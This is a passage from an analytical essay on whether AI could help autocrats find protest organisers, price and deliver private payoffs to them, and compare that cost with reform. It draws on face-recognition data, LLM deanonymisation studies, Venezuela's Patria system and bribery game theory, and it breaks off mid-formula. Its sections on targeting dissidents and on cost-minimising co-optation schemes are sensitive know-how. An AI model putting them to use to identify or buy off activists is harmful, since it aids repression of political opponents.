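Even with a complete list of payments, a researcher couldn't tell whether they quiet protest because, as with parliamentary seats, those who accept may have been willing to cooperate anyway. To measure the effect, the researcher would have to compare them with organisers who were just as willing but never received an offer, and nobody outside the government is likely to know who those organisers are.

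## Can AI identify the people who hold a movement together?

A ruler who wants to pay an organiser privately first has to know who she is. In Kenya, that was easy with Raila Odinga but much harder with the young protesters of 2024, who had no formal leaders. AI could help by recognising people the authorities already know, by finding opponents hidden in a large population, or by working out which participants a movement would struggle to replace. A system that does one of these well may do the others badly. For example, a government that can identify everyone in a crowd may still not know whose absence would lead the others to stop protesting.

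### Recognising a known person

Face recognition software compares faces on camera with photographs on a watchlist, and it now makes very few false matches when police use it carefully. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces that passed its cameras in London in one year. Officers check every alert before acting, and none of the 12 led to an arrest. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports a slightly earlier count, in which the false alert rate was 0.0003%. Eight of the ten false alerts in that count involved black people, although the police said the sample was too small to show a real imbalance.

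Even with so few errors, an alert can be more likely to be wrong than right. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is about the same error rate as in the BBC's count, but the cameras didn't find anyone on the watchlist. The published figures don't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised.

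Mistakes do more harm when police act on a match without checking it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, even though surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

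Several governments use face recognition against protesters. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Turkish security services compared street footage with social media profiles during protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, and detained about 2,000 protesters and journalists. Belarus has searched archived footage of the 2020 and 2021 marches and imprisoned people years after they took part. Russia is further behind, with only about 7% of its 15 million cameras connected to AI by May 2026. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) reports that India's elected government has also used surveillance technology and AI against student protests.

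These systems can show who attended a protest, but not who organised it. Mushro (2026) writes in *France’s Protests Reveal Europe’s Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* that French authorities have put spyware on organisers' phones. To do that, they must already have had some idea who the organisers were.

Recognising people also does not necessarily stop them from protesting. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that Iran installed cameras to detect women who broke the headscarf rules, yet millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by killing protesters on a huge scale.

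Language models have also made it easier to name people who post under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, after removing their names and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly identified 226 (67%) and gave the wrong name for 25. It took minutes to do work that could take a human investigator hours. But all 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably less careful about privacy than an activist in an autocracy would be.

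### Finding hidden opponents

A government that wants to find opponents it doesn't yet suspect has to search the whole population. A prediction system can score everyone and flag those above some threshold. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer real opponents but flags more harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

They give the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is equally accurate for threats and for everyone else, it will probably catch all ten. But it will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct. The security services then have to either investigate thousands of innocent people or ignore a system they have paid for.

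Anastasopoulos and Lian slightly overstate their case when they conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the system were 99.999% accurate, it would wrongly flag only about ten people, and half its flags would be right. Face recognition in London already gives fewer false alerts than that. But police can check a face match by asking for identification, and they have no similar way to check a prediction that a quiet citizen will join a protest next year.

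A system can also reduce false positives by guessing only when it is very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find at least 9% of the matches, with nine out of ten guesses correct. In a million accounts, it would correctly name about nine people, wrongly name one and miss 91.

That estimate is shaky because it implies only about one wrong guess for every million accounts without a match, and the researchers tested 5,000 such accounts, too few to measure a rate that low. Still, finding nine people out of 100 might be enough for a ruler looking for a few people to pay, though not for a security service trying to prevent an uprising.

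Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons to doubt that better models will solve the problem. Once people learn what gets them flagged, they change their slang, leave their phones at home or move to private chats, so a model trained on their earlier behaviour becomes less useful. Local officials also distort the data. They may hide unrest to look competent, or exaggerate threats to look vigilant.

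Documented attempts to find activists this way have had mixed results. The Insider reports that Russia's security service, the FSB, commissioned a system called Spider to pick out activists and opposition figures from media coverage and forecast protest. The contractor couldn't make it work with language models as planned, and officers still use older tools. Belarus uses software to search large volumes of Telegram messages for people with opposition views, though no error rate is public.

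In one case from an OpenAI report on China-linked abuse, a user asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which didn't include their identities. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for social media monitoring tools. The tools ran on other companies' models, so a refusal by ChatGPT wouldn't have stopped them from working.

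*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six working systems, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. It concludes that design choices, such as pooling administrative data for police use, help governments act against people before they have done anything. The study relies on public information about secretive systems, so it can't establish how often a flagged person was an opponent.

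### Does the ruler pay for false positives?

Under China's zero-Covid policy, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine them to their home. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no effective way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that grievances like these helped cause the protests of November 2022, when people across China held up blank sheets of paper. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that this movement grew despite heavy surveillance and censorship.

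Two China specialists interviewed in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* are less sure that false positives lead to revolt. Jennifer Pan, whose research on welfare payments is discussed above, said that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid missing a real threat. She thinks people protested in 2022 because lockdowns had disrupted daily life for a large share of the population, and she doubts that mistakes affecting only a few people would cause a similar backlash. The 10,000 false positives in the example above are just 1% of the population. Molly Roberts, who studies censorship, added that more accurate surveillance might cause less anger and so last longer.

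The calibration dilemma is even weaker for a ruler who wants to buy leaders. Many leaders are public figures because they need to attract followers, so he can start with a list of known activists rather than the whole population. Roberts told Truex that China already focuses its data collection on people with a history of dissent. The table shows how much a shorter list would help if it contained ten real organisers and the system remained 99% accurate.

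| People searched | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | About 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | About 10 | 1 in 2 |

In practice, accuracy would probably fall as the list got shorter. An interest in politics may distinguish an organiser from a random citizen, but not from 990 other activists.

A mistaken offer also does the ruler less harm than a mistaken arrest. Jailing an innocent person angers their relatives, but someone who gets a job by mistake has little reason to complain. If each offer costs $1,000, acting on every flag from the search of a million people would cost about $10 million, and only $10,000 of it would reach real organisers. With the list of 1,000 people, the ruler would spend about $20,000, and half of it would reach real organisers. An official could reduce the waste further by checking the flags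 for a few hours.

Offers to the wrong people waste money and can also expose the scheme. Someone who has never organised anything has no reputation in the movement to protect, and may tell friends about a strange approach from the government. Real organisers, and perhaps the public, would then learn that the state was trying to buy organisers.

People who fear arrest avoid anything that might get them flagged, but people who hope for a payment, like the veterans in Jiangxi, have a reason to get flagged. A system used to find leaders to reward may therefore flag more and more people who are only pretending to lead.

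### Who matters to a movement?

Researchers who study networks treat people as points and the contacts between them as lines. Someone can be central because she has the most contacts or because she is the only link between two groups, such as students and dockworkers. Or she may belong to the core, a group of active people with many ties to one another. The people around the core, with only one or two ties each, make up the periphery.

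These definitions often pick out different people. A singer who posts once about a protest may have a million followers but no part in planning it. A student who connects other students with dockworkers may have only 30 contacts, but the two groups could lose touch if she left.

Two studies in the 2010s questioned how much a movement's core matters. In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015) collected 30 million tweets about the 2013 protests at Gezi Park in Istanbul and mapped who had reposted whom. They divided the 1.9 million users into layers, from the least connected to the most. They then used the follower counts of everyone who posted to calculate how far the protest's messages would have reached without the outer layers.

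Removing the five outermost layers cut the messages' reach by slightly more than half. People in these layers posted little, but the two outermost layers alone held 53% of the users, or about a million people. Messages about the Occupy movement and Spain's Indignados in 2012 followed a similar pattern, but messages about the Oscars and the US minimum wage did not.

Barberá and colleagues calculated the effect of losing the periphery, but no ruler could pay a million people to stop reposting messages. A ruler who buys organisers removes part of the core instead. Most of the reposted messages came from the core, which also had the highest share of users posting from the park. If the core had stopped posting, the periphery would have had much less to pass on. The study also measured how many people might have seen a message, not how many came to the park.

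*Spontaneous Collective Action* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2017) combines records of daily protests in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa over 14 months in 2010 and 2011 with data on individuals' communication and number of connections. Steinert-Threlkeld found that people on the periphery accounted for changes in the level of protest and that people in the core had no effect. He also found some evidence that the core's efforts to mobilise people led to fewer protests.

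If this holds more widely, a ruler could buy off the best-connected people in a movement and see no change in street protests. But the number of connections is a rough guide to someone's role. A union official who organises face to face might have few online contacts and appear peripheral. Counting connections may also miss most of the work organisers do to raise money, settle disputes and negotiate.

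In Granovetter's crowd of a hundred, described earlier, the second person to join mattered because he was willing to follow a single protester. Even a complete map of who knew whom would not have shown that willingness, and he might have had no more friends than anyone else in the square.

Language models might do better than these older methods because they can read messages as well as count them. For example, they could detect that members keep asking the same person to settle arguments. Lermen and colleagues show that models can already extract a lot of personal detail from ordinary posts. Models can probably also infer who has influence in a group, at least when they have access to its conversations.

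Testing that view is much harder. Lermen and colleagues could check their agent's answers against real names. To check a claim that a movement depends on one organiser, researchers would need to know what would have happened without her, which even her colleagues may not know. The model might choose the person who talks most.

### When people hide their views

Repression can also make a government's AI less accurate. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that the more a government represses people, the worse its AI performs, because people who fear punishment stop saying what they think, leaving less useful information in the AI's training data. An earlier abstract of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

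Yang tested the argument with an AI experiment and data on censorship in China. The AI censored less accurately as repression increased, and its accuracy fell most during political crises, when people suddenly said what they really thought. More data didn't easily solve the problem, although data from freer countries helped.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Law (2026) doubts that foreign data can help much. Chinese internet users rely on puns, homophones and cultural references that rarely appear on Western platforms. Law says this is one reason Chinese platforms still need human reviewers to judge ambiguous posts.

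Newer language models probably weaken Yang's argument. Older filters needed many labelled examples of forbidden posts, so they performed much worse when people stopped writing them. Newer models have already learned from text written all over the world and can often work out an unfamiliar joke from its context. The Insider reports that Chinese systems can now recognise sarcasm and read distorted text in images, while humans train the systems and decide the most complex political cases. However, these models still can't learn anything from people who stay silent.

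Silence also protects sympathisers better than organisers. Yang's evidence is about recognising forbidden posts, and a person can support a movement for years without writing one. An organiser has to tell people where to meet and persuade them that others will come. She can keep her plans private, as some Kenyan activists now do, by using encrypted messages or speaking to people in person, but the people she organises still have to know about them.

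Private conversations with chatbots could give a government some of what people leave out of their public posts, since people may ask a chatbot about a political worry they would never share on social media or use one to draft a leaflet. These conversations can also reveal who they are. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on partly redacted transcripts of interviews that an AI had conducted with 33 scientists. The agent appears to have identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, though the researchers couldn't fully verify the matches. The scientists had described their own research, which makes them easier to identify than someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice.

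A government would need access to the conversations, which a small number of companies hold. Roberts told Truex that censorship becomes easier when most people get their information from a few models that the state can control. The same concentration could make surveillance easier, particularly where the companies are domestic and have to obey the government.

The cases of state use described above involve cameras, social media, messaging channels and news coverage, not chatbot records. If a government started arresting people over what they had told a chatbot, users would probably become more guarded, and Yang's problem would return. Private payments would give users less warning, because an organiser who receives a well-timed offer may never find out how the government chose her.

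## Can AI work out what each person would accept, and make the offer?

Once a ruler has found an organiser he wants to pay, he has to guess her minimum price and approach her without prompting her to tell her friends. There appears to be no documented case of a government using AI for either task, and no published test on political opponents. *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025) describes governments using AI for face recognition, predictive policing, censorship, harassment and propaganda, but does not mention offers tailored to individuals. Private offers are hard to observe, so such a programme could easily go unnoticed.

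The evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it comes from experiments on related tasks, such as guessing people's traits or haggling over a price. The rest comes mainly from Venezuela, where the state has for two decades used personal data to punish and reward citizens.

### The closest known case

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), 399 leaked pages from the company describe 170 profiles of Taiwanese politicians, with details of their careers, education, religion and homes. One project aimed to collect at least 50,000 news articles and label the people in them as hardliner, friendly, swing or objective. The company's listed clients include the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible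 for psychological operations against Taiwan.

GoLaxy planned to use the groups in campaigns to divide Taiwanese society, and the reporting on the documents mentions no offers of payments or jobs. A government that wanted to buy politicians would probably start with the swing group, but it couldn't tell from the label how much a person would want.

GoLaxy may not have been able to do everything it advertised. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the documents don't make clear how well its campaigns worked. The company denied doing any psychological profiling and called the reporting misinformation. But The Record reports that the leaked files listed dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, so the company had at least collected material on a large scale.

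### Guessing traits from writing

Language models are good at working out the basic facts of someone's life. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues asked models to infer attributes such as age, occupation, location and income from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human readers had supplied the correct answers from the same profiles, so the test shows that a model can match a careful reader at far lower cost, but not that it can discover things such a reader would miss. Models have improved a great deal since then.

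Personality is harder to guess. Peters and Matz (2024) had models estimate people's scores on five standard personality traits from their Facebook updates. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' self-reported questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Facts about someone's life probably help a ruler more than personality scores do. An organiser with no income and three children may find it harder to refuse a salary than one with a secure job. But two people in the same position can have very different minimum prices, because one of them would be ashamed to take the money. Neither study measured this kind of difference.

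### Simulating an opponent's answer

A more ambitious approach is to build a simulated copy of a person and ask it what that person would do. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart. The copies matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

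The copies did less well in economic games, where participants decided how to divide money or whether to trust a stranger with it. After a similar adjustment for people's inconsistency, the correlation was 0.66. These games are closer to a political offer than a survey is, because real money was at stake.

Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in their *Mega-Study of Digital Twins*. They built digital copies of members of an American panel from their answers to a long series of questions, then compared the copies with the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between the copies' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the copies predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer.

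The two studies differed in their material and their questions, which may explain much of the gap. Park and colleagues drew on long interviews and tested mostly familiar survey questions, while Peng and colleagues tested many new situations. An offer from the government would be a new situation for most organisers.

As a rough calculation of what these correlations would mean for a ruler, suppose organisers' minimum prices typically differ from the average by $10,000. If he offers everyone the average, he will typically be off by that amount. If he has a prediction whose correlation with the true prices is *r*, the best simple use of it cuts his typical error to $10,000 × √(1 − *r*²). That is about $9,800 for a correlation of 0.2 and about $7,500 for 0.66.

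Even that is probably optimistic, because nobody has data on the least that opponents would truly accept, which they would need to train or check a model. An organiser is also unlikely to give the government a two-hour interview, although her conversations with a chatbot might partly substitute for one. Peng and colleagues found that their copies worked better for people with moderate political views, so the copies would be least reliable for the committed opponents a ruler most wants to understand.

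### Does a tailored message work better?

Even if a model can't work out what offer a person would accept, it might still be able to persuade them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated a topic online with either another person or the language model GPT-4. Some debaters received basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that its opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in a debate between two humans. Without them, GPT-4's lead was smaller and could have been due to chance.

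Larger studies have found less benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4, and those tailored to the reader were no more persuasive overall than generic ones. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion, much less than extra training for persuasion or better instructions to the model did.

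These studies suggest that AI can be persuasive without knowing much about its audience. But they measured opinions on issues such as taxes or immigration, often minutes after a conversation in which the participants risked nothing. An organiser who accepts a government post may lose her friends and her reputation. Good wording might keep the offer from sounding insulting, but she would still have much stronger reasons to refuse it than the participants had to keep their opinions.

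### Haggling and personalised prices

AI models can also negotiate. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between these AIs. Warm negotiators, which asked questions and expressed gratitude, tended to do better overall. Dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share of what the two sides were dividing.

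In such an experiment, the researchers tell each side what a deal is worth to it, so they know afterwards who did well. An organiser may not know the least she would accept until somebody makes an offer, and she can overstate it once she realises the government wants her cooperation. The negotiators in the competition also had no reason to walk away out of disgust at the other side.

Companies face a problem more like the ruler's when they try to charge each customer the most they will pay. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company that charged small businesses a monthly fee. The company showed nearly 8,000 new customers prices chosen at random and recorded who bought. Dubé and Misra used the results to estimate how each type of customer responded to price. They calculated that a better single price would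 raise profit by 55%, and that personalised prices would add another 19%.

So most of the gain came from finding one good price for everybody. If political offers work similarly, a ruler could do fairly well with a standard offer and gain only modestly from tailoring it. But organisers probably differ more than small businesses buying the same service, so tailoring would probably help more.

A ruler would have trouble running the same experiment. When ZipRecruiter's price was too high, it lost a sale but could learn from the refusal. A ruler who made random offers to thousands of opponents would insult some of them, and a few would go to the press. Members of a movement also talk to each other, so an organiser who was content with $10,000 may feel cheated when she hears that a colleague got $50,000.

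### Venezuela's list of signatures

Venezuela shows how much a government can do with personal data and very simple software. From late 2002, opponents of President Hugo Chávez organised three petitions for a vote on removing him. More than 4.7 million people signed at least one. Chávez warned that signers' names would be "registered for history", and a billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not". Chávez won the vote in August 2004.

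By then, a program called Maisanta had turned the third petition into a searchable database of all 12.4 million registered voters. Anyone who typed in an identity card number could see the holder's name and address, whether they had signed, and whether they took part in certain social programmes. After the vote, the program spread throughout the public sector.

*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) matched the petition lists to a national household survey. After the list came out, the earnings of people identified as opponents fell by 5% and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. A 2009 working version gives evidence that the list was the likely cause. Signers' earnings and employment had held steady relative to other people's until 2004. After that, those who had signed the third petition, the only one in Maisanta, lost about 9% of their earnings,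 while those who had signed only the first two lost nothing.

The researchers also surveyed 1,248 people in 2008. Of those who had changed jobs since 2002, about one in ten said politics had played a part.

Maisanta was a tool of repression, and it did not work out what each person would accept. It treated a retired teacher who had signed once the same as a full-time activist. But it let thousands of officials who had never met the signers look them up in seconds and decide who kept a job. Officials could also use such a database to target rewards for co-optation, as Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, demonstrated.

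### Rewards by QR code

In 2017, Venezuela hired the Chinese company ZTE to build a database and a mobile payment system for a new identity card, the *carnet de la patria* (homeland card). A Reuters investigation reprinted in the Taipei Times (2018) found that the government increasingly tied the card to subsidised food and health programmes that most Venezuelans relied on.

The card soon became part of election campaigns. In April 2018, Maduro announced a reward for cardholders who registered at "red points" after voting in May, according to the OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region*. *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026) explains that ruling party staff at these kiosks near polling stations scan each voter's card, and the party calls welfare recipients who haven't turned up. Afterwards, those who voted may get a bonus, and those who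 didn't may lose benefits.

The kiosks record who votes but can't detect how they vote. Some people still felt obliged to support the government because of a rumour that the QR code revealed their vote. Without such a rumour, people can take the bonus and vote for the opposition.

The wider platform, called Patria, collects data on far more than turnout. According to Azpúrua and Puyosa, it records users' household members, health providers and bank transfers, and even who borrows their cars. Its web address belongs to the ruling party rather than a state agency. *Venezuela's Digital Repression and Surveillance System* (Puyosa and Azpúrua, 2026), a July 2026 fact sheet for the US Congress, puts the number of registered users at about 20 million, or roughly 90% of adults.

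Despite all this data, there is little sign that Patria is used to work out what individuals would accept. Cevallos mentions an allegation that the government used AI to analyse voter data and flood people with messages, but that doesn't require knowing what each person would take in return for their support. The food boxes linked to the card went to 81.7% of households in 2025, including 63% of non-poor households, according to survey figures cited by the European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA. A benefit that reaches four in five households can't be very closely tailored, and it gives the government power mainly because people fear losing it.

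One study, *How Clientelism Works* (2023), suggests that Venezuela's government aims food at people it might win over. It uses an election for governor that the state of Barinas unexpectedly had to repeat in 2022. Compared with voters in neighbouring Apure, which had no repeat election, voters in Barinas became more likely to receive food packages. The increase was larger for moderate opposition voters and supporters of third parties, as one would expect if the government spends most on people whose support is cheapest to gain. The opposition still won the repeat election. Such targeting doesn't require AI, since local party workers may know which of their neighbours are wavering.

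Many people have taken the card without becoming loyal. Caracas Chronicles' *The Carnet de la Patria Can't Hold Us Down* (2018) describes opponents who got it because they needed the benefits and attached no political meaning to it. The article suggests that having to get the card may even have made them dislike the government more. Others distrusted the government so much that they gave up the benefits, according to Access Now's *Open letter on technology-enabled political violence in Venezuela*.

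Patria did not help Maduro win a fair election either. After the 2024 presidential election, which Puyosa and Azpúrua call stolen, a door-to-door operation led to 1,600 arrests.

Patria has outlasted Maduro, whom US forces removed on 3 January 2026. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president for 180 days. As that term ran out in early July, MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that nobody knew what would come next. Puyosa and Azpúrua found that very little of the surveillance system had changed. After two earthquakes on 24 June, the government was slow to send rescuers, but within 48 hours it began collecting more personal data through Patria and a reporting app.

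Pacheco (2026) reported in *Activan pago del Ingreso Integral y Bono Especial de Fin de Año* that the platform was still paying public workers in November. Routine payments to every public worker aren't bribes, but they keep the database current and give whoever runs the country a direct way to pay almost any adult.

### When an offer makes things worse

A payment system is of limited use against opponents who don't want to be paid. Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that buying off a radical can cost a ruler far more than jailing one. The commitment problem is also worse with radicals, because they are more likely to take the reward and mobilise again later.

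For some people, more money makes an offer less acceptable. Ginges and colleagues (2007) asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students to consider imaginary peace deals that required concessions, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return. Some participants regarded these as sacred values they should never trade away. When the researchers added money or other material benefits to the deal, these participants became angrier and more supportive of violence. They reacted less strongly if the other side made a painful symbolic sacrifice.

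These were public deals on behalf of a whole people, and someone might react differently to a secret personal payment. Still, the experiment suggests that some opponents have no price, and that a system designed to find one could do harm by searching for it. A system that modeled such people well might recommend an apology or an official admission of wrongdoing. That would no longer be a private bribe, and might be part of what the movement had demanded.

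A ruler may only need people to stop acting on their convictions, as with the Argentine peasants. AI may therefore be more useful for finding organisers whose families need a salary than for changing the minds of people who would be insulted by the offer. But an organiser may return to the movement once she finds another job and no longer depends on the money.

### Who makes the offer?

Somebody also has to deliver the offer, and that person may steal from it. Suppose a system correctly estimates that an organiser would accept $20,000. The official who visits her offers $8,000, intending to keep the rest, and she refuses. He reports that she turned down the full amount. The ruler loses the deal, and the system wrongly infers that her price is above $20,000. If many officials do this, the data will make opponents look more expensive or more principled than they are.

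A chatbot could make the offer without an official, but an opposition organiser would have little reason to believe an unknown online account that promised her money. She might suspect a trap by the police or a test by her own movement. To convince her, the government would have to prove that it was behind the offer, and she could then show that proof to others. A digital payment would also leave a record of the amount and date.

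Peru's government fell partly because its intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, filmed himself bribing politicians and other powerful people. In September 2000, a television channel broadcast a recording of him handing cash to an opposition congressman who had agreed to change sides. President Alberto Fujimori called new elections within days and left office that November.

Montesinos kept his recordings partly as leverage over the people he paid. An automated system would also need records, to learn which offers worked. Fewer officials would handle the money, so fewer could steal it. But the engineers who ran the system might be able to copy the entire list of targets, offers and replies, and GoLaxy's own files have leaked.

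## Would targeted payments cost less than reform?

No government has published the accounts of a scheme for buying off organisers, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a reform would cost a ruler $100 million a year. The movement demanding it has ten leaders, and the minimum payments they would accept to leave are $1 million a year for the first, $2 million for the second, and so on up to $10 million for the tenth. The movement collapses if five of them leave.

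### Finding leaders matters more than pricing them

A ruler who knows who the leaders are and what each one's price is can pay off the cheapest five for 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 a year. If he knows who they are but not their prices, he can offer each of them 5 a year. Five accept and five refuse, so he pays 25.

If only one in four of the people he picks out is really a leader, he has to make 40 offers to reach all ten. The 30 bystanders accept 5 a year because they have nothing to give up in return. Five leaders also accept, so he pays 175 a year in total, which is more than reform would cost.

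| What the ruler knows | People he pays | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders and their prices | 5 | 15 |
| The leaders but not their prices | 5 | 25 |
| A list on which one in four is a leader | 35 | 175 |

Most of the saving in this example comes from identifying the leaders. Shortening the list from 40 people to the ten real leaders saves 150, and learning everyone's price saves only another 10. The list can still include some bystanders. Payments cost the same as reform when there are 15 bystanders alongside the ten leaders, so they are cheaper when more than two in five of the people on the list are leaders.

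The example favors the standard offer because it assumes the ruler chooses the right figure. If he offered 4, only four leaders would leave, and he would spend 16 and still face the movement. Personal pricing also saves more when one indispensable person wants far more than the rest. If the cheapest five leaders had prices of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 20, exact offers would cost 24 and a standard offer of 20 would cost 100.

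### New leaders and new opponents

Buying off five leaders doesn't remove the grievance, so other people may step forward. Suppose five new leaders with the same prices appear each year, and the old ones return to opposition unless the ruler keeps paying them. Even if he knows every price, he pays 15 in the first year, 30 in the second and 105 in the seventh, when the payments first cost more per year than reform. Their total cost first exceeds that of reform in year thirteen, at 1,365 against 1,300.

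With a standard offer of 5, the yearly cost passes 100 in year five, and the running total exceeds the cost of reform in year eight. Knowing each person's price saves little in the first year, but it delays by five years the point at which the ruler would have done better to reform.

These dates depend heavily on how fast the movement recovers. If it took three years to produce five new leaders, the yearly cost wouldn't pass 100 until year nineteen. If former leaders lost their followers and the ruler could safely stop paying them, he would never spend more than 15 a year. But this raises the commitment problem again, because leaders who expect him to stop paying have a reason to demand more at the start.

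The choice also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. Over five years, he would spend 225 on payments and 500 on reform. If he doesn't expect to last longer than that, he can leave the growing cost of the payments to his successor.

Payments can also create new opponents, as they did among the veterans in Jiangxi. With a standard offer of 5, the leader who would have accepted 1 gains an extra 4, and someone who only poses as a leader may gain almost the full 5. Paying 15 such people would raise the ruler's bill from 25 to 100.

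If the government paid each opponent only the least they would accept, people would have much less reason to become opponents for the money. But once people suspect that it pays more to those who seem determined, they have a reason to act determined. Keeping the payments secret would also reduce the incentive to become an opponent, but people would still become opponents because the water is dirty.

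### Buying a group for almost nothing

A ruler might pay far less than 15 if he could make each leader's payment depend on what the others do. Dal Bó illustrates this in *Bribing Voters* (2004; journal version 2007) with a property developer who wants to build on a green that three neighbours own together. They decide by majority vote, and all three would lose by selling at the developer's price.

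The developer promises each of the three neighbours a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. Voting yes is then the better choice whatever the other two do, because each neighbour gets the penny and the developer covers any loss their vote causes. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays three pennies.

The ruler could try this on the ten leaders. This example assumes that each leader's price reflects only what she would lose if the movement collapsed. He promises six of them 0.01 each for leaving, plus 10 if exactly four others leave, because her departure would then bring down the movement. Each of the six does better by leaving, whatever she expects the others to do, so all six leave. Since each leaves along with five others, no single departure is decisive, and he pays only 0.06 in total.

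The ruler doesn't need to know each leader's price, because an offer of 10 is enough for even the most expensive one and he never has to pay it. But he does need six leaders to leave, one more than the minimum. If only five left, each would be decisive and he would owe them 50 in total.

The scheme works only if the leaders believe the ruler. Dal Bó assumes that the outsider keeps promises, as a large company might if it expected to lobby one legislature after another and wanted a good reputation. A ruler who owed five leaders 50 could claim that a sixth had left. Members of a committee can check such a claim by counting the votes, but leaders who have quietly abandoned a movement have no similar record.

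If the leaders trust only a plain offer of money to leave, the discount largely disappears. Dal Bó shows that an outsider limited to such offers must compensate a full majority to be sure of winning. For the ten leaders, that brings the cost back to 15. The same happens if the outsider can see the result but not who voted for it.

Leaders who would be ashamed to sell out are harder to buy this way, because they would feel ashamed whether or not their departure was decisive. A later version of Dal Bó's model includes such a penalty, which may come from a voter's conscience or from constituents who punish a bad vote. If shame accounts for half of each leader's price, the ruler has to cover that half for all six people who leave, which costs at least 10.5. If it accounts for more than about 70%, paying the cheapest five in full costs him less.

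The scheme would also fail against a movement that could continue with a single leader. The ruler would have to buy off all ten leaders, and because any one of them could keep the movement going by refusing, he would pay 55. That is much more than a few pennies, but still less than the reform would cost.

In Dal Bó's model, voters can't protect themselves just by talking and agreeing to vote no, because each still gains by breaking the agreement. They need a pact they can enforce, for example one that makes anyone who votes yes pay the others. Dal Bó suggests that political parties may be useful partly because they can discipline members who take outside money. A loose network of organisers has less power to discipline its members.

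### Simple offers to more people than necessary

A ruler can get some of the same discount without complicated promises. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, study a buyer who doesn't know what each committee member would accept. In their example, the buyer needs two of three votes, and each member's loss from the proposal is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

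A buyer who approaches only two members must offer each 1 to be certain of winning, for a total of 2. If the buyer approaches all three, slightly more than 8/27 each is enough, for a total of about 0.89. The extra member makes any one vote less likely to decide the result, so each member gives less weight to the harm their own vote might do.

The same calculation works for a movement. Suppose that everyone knows only that each leader's price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. If the leaders with prices below *v* leave, a leader whose price is exactly *v* expects to lose her price multiplied by the chance that exactly four of the other nine leave:

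*v* × 126 × (*v*/10)⁴ × (1 − *v*/10)⁵

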